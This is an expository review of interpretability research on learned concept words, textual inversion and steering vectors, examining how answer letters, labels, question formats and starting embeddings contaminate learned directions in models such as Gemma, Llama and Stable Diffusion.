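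When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma answered in fragments: "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." A later blog post on the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, notes that the learned word produces this terse tone but a plain request for a single sentence does not. The learned word may therefore encode terseness as well as sentence count. The training answers were all terse, since each was a single sentence with no introduction or commentary. "Lack" would then be a good synonym for the incidental terseness but only a fair one for the intended concept, since the tiramisu recipe has more than one sentence.

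"Lack" may not be special, since quite a few words seem to shorten Gemma's answers when they appear in the same slot. In the later experiments, asking for a "text" answer cut the average to 17.7 sentences, "assertion" to 13.1 and "statement" to 7.0, while "record" had almost no effect. Even "accurate", which Hewitt and colleagues chose as a neutral starting word, reduced Gemma's answers from 787 words to 597. The natural comparison would be a few dozen randomly chosen nouns and adjectives, the equivalent of a random-direction control, but Hewitt and colleagues do not report one.

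The effect on Gemini also has a fairly ordinary explanation. Two models, especially two from the same company, might independently read a "lack answer" as an answer that lacks things, and some people might too. In that case, "lack" would still be a useful discovery about the learned word, but weaker evidence for a concept that only machines share.

### Traces of the starting word

Some of the synonyms in the table may come from the starting words, "accurate" and "single", since they look more like those words than like the concepts. This is an interpretation of the tables that Hewitt and colleagues do not make, and it is stronger for some words than for others.

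The best example is the word for frequent use of "like". Gemma's five synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of them relates to saying "like", and they closed only 1% to 5% of the gap. In one reply, Gemma listed them and then began to discuss the concept of "single", a word that was not in the question. With the one-sentence word, Gemma similarly gave an example of an "accurate" answer and put "accurate" in quotation marks "as you requested".

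The list for refusal seems to combine two sources. The first five words, "ineffective", "unproductive", "inefficient", "nonfunctional" and "deficient", fit an unhelpful answer, while the last five, "element", "component", "part", "unit" and "segment", are closer to "single". In the raw scores, the first five closed 15% to 44% of the gap, and the last five only about 1% to 9%.

The words may have kept their old meanings because training used each one only in the request "Give me a ___ answer" and changed its embedding only as far as that helped to produce the right answers. The loss did not penalise the embedding for still meaning "single" in a question about synonyms. Where the behaviour has no natural synonym, as with saying "like" a lot, such a question may bring out only the old meaning. Similarly, in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a model asked directly about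 a soft token usually equated it with the space character it started from.

Other explanations fit several of the lists equally well. "Exact" and "precise", which closed 36% and 48% of the gap, are near-synonyms of "accurate", but they also suggest a short answer. "Unmatched" and "unrivaled" could come from "single" by way of "unique", or from flattery. "Tiny" is only loosely related to "single", so it is weak evidence either way.

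The word for long answers is a counterexample. It also started from "accurate", but its synonyms were words like "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy". It was the least effective of the seven words, so if weak training preserved the starting meaning, one would expect this word to have kept it.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, provide two more counterexamples. They trained two words for Mistral 7B Instruct, one for answers under 50 words and one for answers suited to schoolchildren, and started both from "general". The words closed 95.5% and 69.2% of the gap, respectively. The model gave "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct" as synonyms for the first word, and "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple" for the second. None of these is related to "general". "Momentary" and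 "fleeting" describe short times rather than short texts, so the model seems to have connected the first word with shortness more broadly.

Park and colleagues used a different model from Hewitt and colleagues and a sharper contrast between chosen and rejected answers, and either difference might matter. Park's rejected answers showed the opposite of the concept, such as answers of 400 to 450 words for the new word meaning a short answer, while Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma's default answers.

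Every word for length began as "accurate" and every other word as "single", so the effect of the starting word can't be separated from that of the concept. A direct test would be to train each word twice on the same examples, once from each starting word, and compare the synonyms.

Researchers can also choose a starting embedding that cancels a particular trace in advance. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) does this to test whether models can learn the singular and plural of an invented noun. Both forms start from the average embedding of 28 singular nouns and their plurals, such as "cat" and "cats". This starting point cannot bias the result towards singular or plural, although it still contains whatever the nouns have in common.

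### Brief wrong answers and short likely ones

Gemma gave "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro" as synonyms for the wrong-answer word, and its longer replies mentioned truncated sentences, missing words and "a digital shrug". None of this follows from the request for incorrect answers. If the stronger model tended to write short wrong answers, training on them could have made the word encode brevity. Hewitt and colleagues do not report the length of these training answers, or of Gemma's answers with the new word, so it is unclear whether this happened. Smallness might also be left over from "single", and an unfamiliar word might lead Gemma to talk about incomplete and broken text. Counting the words in the training answers would be an easy first check.

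A second experiment gives better evidence, because Hewitt and colleagues measured properties that appeared in answers without being requested. They trained three words together, one for shorter answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for "likely" answers, meaning those that a Gemini model assigns a higher average probability than a reference answer. Some training examples paired a request for several properties with an answer that had all of them. The table shows how often Gemma's answers had each property.

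| Request | Short | More numbers | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| numerical | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| likely | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| numerical and likely | 4% | 77% | 24% |

The word for short answers produced likely answers slightly more often than the word for likely answers did. The word for likely answers also produced short answers 63% of the time. Someone who saw only the outputs would have trouble telling which word had been used.

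The overlap was already in the training examples, of which Hewitt and colleagues list 289 labelled both short and likely and 176 labelled likely alone. But this does not prove that shortness entered the embedding of the "likely" word. Short answers may tend to be more probable under Gemini. If so, a word that encodes only shortness would also make answers likely, and shortness could be a legitimate way for the "likely" word to produce likely answers.

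Hewitt and colleagues argue that the "likely" word does more than shorten answers. Adding it to a request for numbers raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24%, while the share of short answers stayed at about 4% or 5%, so shortening does not explain the increase. However, the share of answers with more numbers fell from 97% to 77%. Numerical answers were rarely likely, so the word may have made some answers more likely just by weakening the request for numbers.

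In a related case from their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word for "good" by contrasting the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, a negated form they had never trained, Gemma declined, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often the lowest-scoring answers, so the rejected answers in the training data probably included many of them. The word may therefore partly encode the difference between answering and refusing. Over 50 samples per request, Gemma gave its "extremely good" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

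### Words learned from definitions

All of these words were trained on examples of a behaviour, whereas Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained words on texts about a concept. They replaced every occurrence of the concept's name in a set of definitions with a new word, then adjusted the new word's embedding so that a frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct predicted the definitions as well as possible. Each definition pulls the embedding in a slightly different direction, and Sastre and Rosá expect the embedding that best fits all of them to capture the concept itself. It would also capture anything else the definitions share, such as a common style.

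One of their words stands for hallucinations, the confident but false statements that language models sometimes produce. GPT-5 wrote its 20 definitions, which mention the term 102 times. Sastre and Rosá then asked the model 1,000 difficult factual questions and put the word into the general instructions, either as something to generate or as something to avoid.

| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
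|---|---|---|---|
| do not generate ___ | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| none | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
| generate ___ | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% |

Sastre and Rosá emphasise that hallucinations fall under one instruction and rise under its opposite. But the rise is only 2.5 percentage points, about 1.2 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. Larger changes occurred under both instructions, with the model giving fewer correct answers and declining to answer more often. Perhaps the definitions made the model more cautious about facts in general, or perhaps any strange word in the instructions would have this effect. Testing an unrelated learned word in the same two sentences would help separate these possibilities.

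A second word stands for recasting, a technique in which a language teacher corrects a pupil's mistake by repeating the sentence in its correct form. When pupils' answers contained errors, the word raised the rate of recasting from 23% to 62%. When the answers were already correct, the model still "corrected" 54% of them, compared with 8% without the word, although its instructions limited the technique to mistakes. The word conveyed the technique better than the condition for using it. Putting the full definitions in the prompt led the model to "correct" even more of the correct answers (90%).

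In the most informative comparison, Sastre and Rosá trained one word on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on an invented 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", a fictional landmark in Montevideo. They then tested each word with ten prompts, including factual questions, requests for a summary or a joke, and analogies.

With the Eiffel Tower word, the model gave the correct builder and city. With the Austral Tower word, it described a large, famous tower associated with Montevideo, but made up a builder, a height and a construction date. When completing one sentence with the tower's location, it even gave Buenos Aires a higher probability than Montevideo. Both words led to almost the same joke about the tower's "angle".

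So a word can give access to far more than its embedding contains. The facts about the Eiffel Tower were already in the model's weights, and the embedding only had to point to them. A word learned for politeness or flattery might likewise bring in everything the model associates with the concept, including associations that don't appear in the word's training examples.

Sastre and Rosá conclude that such words capture a theme but do not reliably store new facts. This result is qualitative, since it rests on ten prompts and one invented tower. It probably doesn't reflect a limit on what an embedding can hold, because they cite experiments, including their own, in which a single trained embedding made a frozen model reproduce a whole text exactly. Training made only three passes over the articles for the tower words, but at least 200 over the definitions for the hallucination word, so more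 training might have stored more facts. However, an embedding trained to reproduce one text has only that text to predict, while the tower word had to help predict many different passages.

### Pseudo-words for images

Textual inversion learns an embedding for a pseudo-word, S*, from a few pictures. The embedding affects the image generator only through a frozen text encoder, which combines it with the other words of the caption. The encoder's output then guides the generator's layers.

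The caption also affects how much of the background the pseudo-word encodes. If the caption is "A photo of S* on a red sofa", the ordinary words can account for the sofa, so S* is less likely to encode it.

#### Viewpoint and background

In *Viewpoint Textual Inversion*, Burgess, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2023) tested whether a pseudo-word can encode something as abstract as a camera position. They trained a small network that takes the camera's position and outputs the embedding of a "view word", while keeping the image generator, Stable Diffusion, frozen. Their first experiment used a handful of photographs of one scene, with captions that combined the view word with an ordinary description such as "a photo of a statue".

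The view word could produce views from camera positions between those in the photographs. But it did not work for other scenes, because it had also encoded the content of the training scene. The ordinary word "statue" carries little information about this particular statue, so the view word had to encode the remaining details.

The second experiment used 88 scenes, each with its own "scene word", and a set of view words shared by all of them. Because a scene word appears with every view of its scene and a view word appears with many different scenes, scene words should encode the objects and view words the camera position. This worked fairly well. Adding a view word to a prompt for a brown teddy bear, which was not among the training scenes, turned the bear in the requested direction, but the backgrounds of the generated images still resembled those of the training photographs.

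A toy calculation suggests why. Suppose that a photograph of scene j from position i is a sum of three parts: the view vᵢ, the scene sⱼ, and a background b that is the same in every photograph. Training can fit the photographs perfectly with

view word = vᵢ + λb  and  scene word = sⱼ + (1 − λ)b

for any value of λ, because the two shares of the background always add up to b. The loss does not care how the background is divided. But once someone uses the view word without a scene word, its share λb becomes visible. Adding more scenes with the same background would not help, while varying the background would.

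Real image generators do not simply add the words in a prompt together. Burgess and colleagues show example images but do not measure how much of the training background appears in them. They suggest that future work use more varied training scenes and learn the object word before the view word.

#### A style learned from one painting

With only one training picture, there are no other examples to compare it with, so it is impossible to tell from the data which properties belong to the concept. In *Inversion-Based Style Transfer with Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2022) try to learn an artistic style from one painting. They train a small network to compute the pseudo-word's embedding from the painting, then use the pseudo-word to redraw photographs.

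The word learned from the painting transfers brushwork and colour, but also the shapes of objects and sometimes the objects themselves. Cars in a photograph become roadsters like those in the painting, and a portrait gains a headdress of flowers. Zhang and colleagues count such elements as part of the style, so by their definition the transfer succeeds, but the same elements would be incidental to a user who wanted only the brushwork. The painting alone does not determine which elements belong to the intended style.

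Their measurements do not settle the question either. The reported similarity between the generated images and the painting is 78.9%, against 68.8% for ordinary textual inversion. It was measured with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a common space, and the score may rise whether the images copy the painting's roadster or its brushstrokes.

#### A separate word for the context

One remedy for unwanted content in a learned word is to give that content its own word. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) does this in a method called TIME, which edits a photograph until an image classifier changes its answer, in order to find out what the classifier relies on. For a classifier that detects smiles, the method has three steps.

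1. They learn a context word from all the training photographs, with the caption "A ___ picture". It should absorb what the photographs have in common, such as a face in the centre.
2. They learn one word for each class, from only those photographs that the classifier assigns to it. The caption now contains both the context word and the class word, so the class word need not describe the shared content again.
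3. They turn a photograph back into noise using the caption for its present class, then regenerate it using the caption for the other class.

(For better results they actually use three embeddings for each of these words.) During the regeneration, the generator's noise prediction ε̂ becomes

ε̂(target) + w · [ε̂(target) − ε̂(source)]

where "target" and "source" are the two captions and w sets the strength. The difference in brackets works much like the subtraction behind a steering vector. What the two captions share tends to cancel, and what distinguishes them grows with w. If smiling people in the photographs also tended to be younger, youth could remain in the difference, and the context word would not remove it.

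Jeanneret and colleagues tested the context word on 1,000 photographs of faces. With the word, 92.9% of the edits changed the classifier's output, compared with 73.9% with a generic description in its place. However, the edited faces resembled the originals less (a similarity of 0.673 against 0.748), which seems the opposite of what a cleaner class word should achieve.

The comparison is not quite fair, because successful edits usually require larger changes. Another experiment allows a fairer one. With the context word and fewer noise steps, 74.0% of the edits succeeded, almost the same rate as without the context word. Similarity was slightly better with the context word, at 0.771 against 0.748, but a second measure of unwanted change was still better without it, at 2.41 against 2.66 (lower is better). The benefit at equal success is therefore mixed. None of these figures directly measures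 how much context remains in the class words.

The method worked less well on street scenes, with a classifier that decides whether a car should stop or drive on. TIME changed most of the image, including parts that had no obvious connection to the decision. In one example, the edit from "stop" to "drive on" removed the red lights and added motion blur. The classifier may use blur as a cue, or the class word may have learned it only because photographs taken from moving cars are often blurred. Adding only the blur to the original photograph and rerunning the classifier would show whether blur affects the decision.

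## Steering vectors that carry the answer letter, the label or the question format

Multiple-choice questions give the maker of a steering vector close control over incidental features, because the two texts in a pair can be identical up to the answer letter. But Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the letter strongly influenced how well their vectors worked, even when the letters were balanced.

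### Steerability and wrong-way steering

Tan and colleagues computed vectors for 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the datasets consist of 1,000 questions that a language model wrote about a single trait, such as a preference for immediate rewards. The two options are statements in some datasets and "Yes" and "No" in others, where the model has to decide whether it would say something like "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". They balanced "Yes" and "No" in the same way as the letters.

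Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering in *logits*, the raw scores that a model computes for every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The score for a question is

m(α) = (logit of the positive answer's letter) − (logit of the negative answer's letter)

where α is the strength of the steering. They measured m at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. *Steerability* is the slope of that line. For these seven strengths, the least-squares formula reduces to

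steerability = (1/7) Σ α · m(α)

Steerability is the slope of m with respect to the steering strength α, so if m rises by 2 whenever α rises by 1, the steerability is 2. A model's general preference for an answer letter, such as A, adds the same amount to m at every strength, so it doesn't affect steerability.

The slope can describe a whole dataset or a single question. A negative slope for a question means that the vector makes the intended answer less likely, and Tan and colleagues call such questions anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half of the test questions were anti-steerable. The hardest datasets, such as the one about immediate rewards, also tended to split into two clusters of questions with quite different slopes.

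The slope often varied with the letter of the positive answer. The models were easier to steer when that letter was B on a dataset about accepting a new, neutral goal, and when it was A on one about self-awareness. They were usually easier to steer toward "Yes" than toward "No". Letter and wording together explain a large share of the variance between questions in some datasets but leave most of it unexplained in others. A badly chosen layer is probably not the reason, because when Tan and colleagues searched all the layers again for the worst datasets, the best was nearly always the one they had used.

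### Extra content or an uneven response?

Tan and colleagues suspected that their vectors encode incidental features such as the answer letter. Making A and B the positive answer equally often seems like it should prevent this. When B is positive, the difference between the two activations contains the concept plus "B minus A". When A is positive, it contains the concept minus "B minus A", so the letter cancels in the average.

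But it cancels only if "B minus A" has the same size in both kinds of pair. If its size is 1.2 when B is positive and 0.8 when A is positive, the average contains (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2 units of "B minus A", and collecting more pairs does not reduce this.

A vector from balanced pairs can therefore still push the model towards one letter. If the concept in the vector raises m by 0.5 and the letter adds a push of 1 towards B, steerability is 1.5 on questions where B is the positive answer and −0.5 where A is. The vector then steers the model away from the positive answer on half of the questions, which form a separate cluster.

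Alternatively, the vector may contain only the concept, and the model may respond to it unevenly. Perhaps the later layers turn "prefer the immediate reward" into an answer more easily when that option is B. This could give steerabilities of, say, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for A. A vector with a concept effect of 1 and a push toward B of 0.5 would produce the same numbers, so steerability alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

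Negative slopes are somewhat harder to explain by an uneven response, because the model would have to react to more of the concept by moving away from the option that shows it. A push toward one answer letter better explains the datasets where many questions move the wrong way, at least where the two clusters match the two letters. In some of these datasets, the vector may instead contain almost nothing relevant, which would move about half of the questions the wrong way by chance.

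One test would be to apply the vector to multiple-choice questions unrelated to the concept. If the vector pushes the model toward the letter B itself, it should raise B on these questions too, which an uneven response to the concept should not do. Another test would be to compute the "B minus A" direction at the same layer from many kinds of questions, remove it from the vector, and measure the slopes again.

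Tan and colleagues have evidence that the datasets matter. The preferred letter changes from one dataset to the next, so it is not a general bias of either model. The same datasets also tend to be easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Both explanations remain possible, however, since two models could respond unevenly to the same questions.

### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

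Braun looked for signs of unreliable steering in the training activations of 36 of these datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat, 250 pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. For each pair, he computed the cosine similarity between the finished vector v and Δ, the difference between the positive and negative activations. The average over all pairs is the *directional agreement*. When directional agreement was high, steering had larger effects and fewer questions shifted in the opposite direction to the one intended. The share of questions that shifted in the opposite direction ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

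The second warning sign was overlap. Braun projected the activations onto the line along v and computed

d′ = (distance between the two means) / (typical spread within each group)

Datasets with a larger d′, where the positive and negative activations overlap less, were also easier to steer.

When the differences in a dataset point in dissimilar directions, much of each one cancels in the average. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the vector would be the vector's length divided by theirs, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and under 0.25 for the least. A difference four times as long as the vector, with a cosine of 0.25, has a component perpendicular to the vector that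 is almost four times the vector's length.

Some of that perpendicular component must come from the answer letter, because the maker deliberately alternated the letter. Braun therefore treats the letter effect as one case of a broader problem, in which the individual differences point in too many directions for a single vector to represent.

A vector can have high agreement and still encode more than the intended concept. In the earlier toy case where every polite answer was also one unit longer, agreement is perfect even though the vector contains as much length as politeness.

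Braun also varied the training prompts. Four of his seven prompt types ended in a filled-in answer, as in the work of Tan and colleagues. The other three left the answer out and used an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples, or both. For these three, he recorded the activations just before the model would answer. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. But every type steered between 29% and 43% of all test questions the wrong way, and datasets that were difficult with one type were usually difficult with the others.

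Leaving out the filled-in answer did not fix the problem, which is some evidence against the letter-push explanation. It is not conclusive, because Braun does not separate these figures by letter, and he tested every vector on multiple-choice questions, which may have favoured the vectors trained on that format.

The prompts with instructions also show that changing a prompt to raise directional agreement does not necessarily improve the vector. Without a filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough to give nearly the final vector for most datasets, with a cosine above 0.95, probably because the pairs repeat the same instructions. But these vectors were no more reliable than the rest. Agreement can still help rank behaviours when the prompts have the same form.

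Braun explains this by suggesting that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction in the model, though he acknowledges that his evidence is correlational. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines the same idea with more measures, including signal-to-noise ratios and the shape of the two clouds of activations.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses a different kind of predictor, based on the steered text itself. The model writes a few tokens with the vector on, then reads the same tokens with it off. A classifier compares the activations from the two runs and predicts whether the steering will succeed. On new combinations of prompts and familiar concepts, it reached an F1 score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. This can avoid generating a long bad answer, but it does not identify what is wrong with the vector.

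*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the family of concepts being steered, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering vector. The paper's explanation is that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. This conclusion seems premature, because if the vector also contains a letter or a style, an activation can point away from it for that reason even when the model encodes the concept.

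Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still worked when the prompt changed, for example when an added message told the model no humans were watching it. Datasets that were steerable under the original prompt mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a limitation because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it does not already show.

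### When every failure has the same label

Balancing is harder when the model gives only one of the possible answers, as in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, by Yuan and Vlachos. Their main model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, reads two statements and must say whether the first implies the second ("entailment") or rules it out ("contradiction"). It correctly infers from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also wrongly infers from "Alice is married to Bob" that Alice is married to Alice.

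In a test of 16,384 questions, the model labelled none of the 4,957 contradictions correctly. It still scored 69.6% because it almost always answered "entailment", which was the correct answer to nearly 70% of the questions.

Yuan and Vlachos tried to repair this with a steering vector at layer 13 of 16, computed as the mean activation on 100 successes minus the mean activation on 100 failures. All 200 questions were contradictions, so the type of question was the same on both sides. The answers were not. Every success ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in the word "entailment", so

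v ≈ (mean activation for the output "contradiction") − (mean activation for the output "entailment")

They call this the *label-outcome confound*. There seems to be a second confound, because the successes came from prompts with worked examples (the model never succeeded without them), while the failures came from the ordinary prompt.

Switching the vector on only for contradiction questions raised accuracy to 100% with no side effects. The lack of side effects means little, because the vector was never active on other questions.

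#### The cross-rule transfer test

Their test for this problem, *cross-rule transfer*, has four steps.

1. Find related rules that the model already handles well, with an accuracy of at least 95%.
2. Apply the vector to every question about those rules.
3. Count the answers that change from right to wrong.
4. Check whether the new errors all consist of the label that the vector was supposed to promote.

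On 500 entailment questions, the steering vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 errors were false contradictions. A vector that improves reasoning should leave correct answers unchanged, so this result suggests that the vector pushes the model towards answering "contradiction". Testing on unrelated tasks such as trivia could easily have failed to reveal the damage, because neither "entailment" nor "contradiction" is a possible answer there.

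Changing when the vector is added gives even more direct evidence. The model writes its reasoning before it gives a label. Adding the vector only during the reasoning repaired nothing, while adding it only at the label reproduced the whole effect.

When Yuan and Vlachos shuffled which examples counted as successes and computed a new steering vector, it also turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". Random vectors of the same length did not change the answers, so that control alone would have made the original vector look specific to the task. Shuffling should leave only a small accidental difference between the groups, but they rescaled each vector to a fixed length before adding it, which magnifies that difference. If the activations vary mainly along the label direction, the accidental difference will mostly lie along it too, and whether it points towards "contradiction" or "entailment"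 should be a matter of chance.

They also compared the vector with a much cruder intervention, adding 3 to the logit of the desired label. The two gave identical accuracies on three other reasoning tests. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both interventions made the model give the same label to every question, which guarantees equal accuracy. On one of the tests, accuracy was 50% both before and after steering, even though every answer had changed.

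#### Was the vector just too strong?

Yuan and Vlachos use a steering strength of 1.5 for their main results and write that no strength restores the contradictions without damaging the entailments. But their table of strengths lists 100% accuracy at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, in the same column as 69.6% without steering. An appendix describes the 100% figures as results on contradictions only, but the 69.6% is for the mixed set of questions. If the 100% figures also cover the mixed set, a weaker vector corrected every contradiction without damaging any entailments.

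Even that would not show that the vector had improved the model's reasoning. Suppose the logit of "entailment" exceeds that of "contradiction" by 5 on true entailments and by 1 on contradictions. The model then always answers "entailment". Subtracting 3 from the gap makes every answer correct, and subtracting 6 makes every answer "contradiction". Both interventions only push the model towards "contradiction", and the smaller one works because the model already distinguished the two cases but had the wrong threshold.

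Cross-rule transfer can show that pushing the model towards a label does damage, but a vector that pushes by the right amount would still pass the test. Passing is therefore weaker evidence than Yuan and Vlachos suggest when they classify a vector that passes as a general repair of reasoning.

The same experiments include a vector that seems to carry the answer format. On three further tests, a DeepSeek model almost never answered in the required form, and its accuracy was between 0% and 6%. Steering raised its accuracy to between 94% and 100%. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector forces the model to output a label that happens to be correct. But on one of these tests the two answers were equally common, so a fixed label would have scored only 50%. More likely, the vector supplied the format and the model supplied the answers. Judged by accuracy alone, the change would still have looked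 like a large gain in reasoning.

#### Three proposed repairs

Yuan and Vlachos name three ways of keeping the label out of the vector but report no results for any of them, so other evidence is needed to judge how well each would work.

Balancing by class would require both labels to appear equally often among the successes and among the failures. The failures would then have to include cases where the model wrongly answered "contradiction", but the main model made only two such errors on 500 entailment questions. Misleading prompts could produce more of these errors, but the prompts would then differ between the successes and the failures.

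Projecting out the label direction needs no new examples. If u is a vector of length 1 along the difference between the two labels' output directions, which the model uses to compute their logits, the repaired vector is

v′ = v − (v · u) u

Projecting the label out of a steering vector may remove what makes the vector work. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies a comparable case, vectors that make a model call one software tool instead of another. The paper splits each vector into a part along the output direction of the tool name's first token and a remainder at right angles to it. At the last layer, the remainder alone was much less effective than the whole vector. In earlier layers, projection can instead leave some of the label in the vector, because the model may represent the coming label in a direction that differs from the label's output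 direction.

The third repair is to swap the labels between examples, so that the same word stands for opposite answers. In pilot runs, Yuan and Vlachos replaced the labels with "Yes" and "No" or with "A" and "B". The model still failed on every contradiction, and they report that the vectors still followed the labels. New words create the same confound unless they also switch meanings from one example to the next. A design that switches them resembles the balanced letters of Tan and colleagues and shares any unevenness that remains in that method.

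Yuan and Vlachos tried using the direction along which the activations vary most instead of the difference between means, but accuracy on the entailment questions still fell to 44.2%. A vector from more natural sentence pairs also reduced accuracy on questions that the model had handled well, to 35.4%.

Some vectors do more than directly promote a word. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies a vector that makes a reasoning model go back over its work, often with the word "Wait". The paper finds that the vector's alignment with the output directions for such words cannot explain this effect. This rules out only direct promotion as the explanation, because later layers could still use the vector to make "Wait" more likely.

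### The same relation in three question formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied *function vectors*, which make a model carry out a task it would normally pick up from a few examples in the prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". They kept the relation constant and varied the form of the question.

A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few *attention heads*, the components of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. To choose the heads, Opiełka and colleagues took a prompt with examples of opposites and replaced the words on the left, as in "house → cold, eagle → small", so that the pairs were no longer opposites. They then inserted one head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector sums the outputs of the heads with the largest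 effects.

They also built *concept vectors* from heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, regardless of format. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, and their top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models (7 to 72 billion weights).

The experiment covered seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and past tenses, in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French and English multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they came from different relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles if one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice.

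Opiełka and colleagues tested the vectors on prompts that mixed three examples of one relation with two examples of translation from English into French. Without steering, the model usually continued with a translation. For the word "salty", it gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and the opposite, "sweet", 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most from adding a vector for opposites.

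| Vector | Source of the vector | Largest gains, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| function | open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 |
| function | open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 |
| function | multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 |
| concept | open-ended English | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| concept | open-ended French | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| concept | multiple choice | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

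The tokens "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". So the French function vector carried both the relation and the language, while the multiple-choice vector mainly produced the bracket that precedes an answer letter.

The function vectors may encode something like "answer in the other language" rather than a specific language. In the two larger models, but not the others, vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, perhaps because French was the only foreign language in the mixed prompts.

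Opiełka and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to answer with the word itself instead of a letter. The function vectors still grouped by format, so the need to output a letter does not explain the difference between formats either.

#### Is the format really incidental?

One could object that multiple choice is a different task, because the model has to compare the options and select one. A vector for answering such questions would then naturally differ from a vector for producing a word from memory. Similarly, the French examples pair French words with their French opposites, so "give the French opposite" describes them just as well as "give the opposite".

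Function vectors also average outputs on only one kind of prompt, whereas ordinary steering vectors subtract a negative side. If both sides are multiple-choice questions, the subtraction cancels anything that all such questions share. One could do something similar for function vectors by subtracting the average over all seven relations within each format and then comparing what is left. This would probably not remove every difference, since Braun's vectors did have a negative side and their cosines still went as low as 0.07.

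Nearly perpendicular vectors can contain the same concept. Suppose two vectors share a relation part of length 1, and each has its own format part of length 5, perpendicular to the relation part and to the other format part. Their cosine is 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04. Opiełka and colleagues found signs of such a shared part. When they took an attention head's average output from multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into corrupted open-ended English prompts, the probability of the right answer rose by up to 0.23. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, at 0.02.

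Concept vectors are less tied to the format than function vectors, but they had smaller effects when the formats matched, and almost none when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They seem to strengthen a relation that the model has already inferred from the prompt. In Spanish prompts, for instance, a concept vector from English examples promoted the Spanish opposite, while the prompt determined the language. Such a vector would do little to introduce a behaviour that is absent from the prompt.

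### What balanced examples can and cannot repair

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that the difference in means approximately isolates the concept when all other components have similar averages on both sides. Balancing the dataset can achieve this for a known feature if the necessary examples exist and the feature contributes equally to each kind of pair.

Every feature that varies from pair to pair adds noise. With filled-in answer letters, Braun needed about 150 pairs before the vectors for most datasets had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those from 500 pairs. Filtering also removes examples. Wang and colleagues contrast lists of clues for two related words, such as "bank" and "treasury". They put some of the same clues in both lists and discard pairs that are unbalanced or reveal the answer, which left about 130 of 500 candidate pairs for each combination of words.

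The resulting vectors were fairly precise. On a scale from 0 to 2, they scored 1.28 for producing the target word's meaning where it fitted and 0.18 in unrelated sentences. A simpler vector, computed by subtracting the words' input embeddings, scored 0.43 where the meaning fitted and disturbed unrelated text much more. The two methods differ in far more than balance, so the comparison does not show how much the matched clues contributed.

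Question format needs a different remedy from answer letters. If all the examples are multiple-choice questions, the two sides are perfectly balanced for format, but the vector may still work only on such questions. The examples therefore have to cover several formats. For vectors without a negative side, adding formats helps slowly. In the example with a relation part of 1 and format parts of 5, averaging over k formats shrinks the combined format part to 5/√k, so it takes 25 formats to make it as small as the relation part. Subtracting a negative side within each format and then averaging should be much more efficient.

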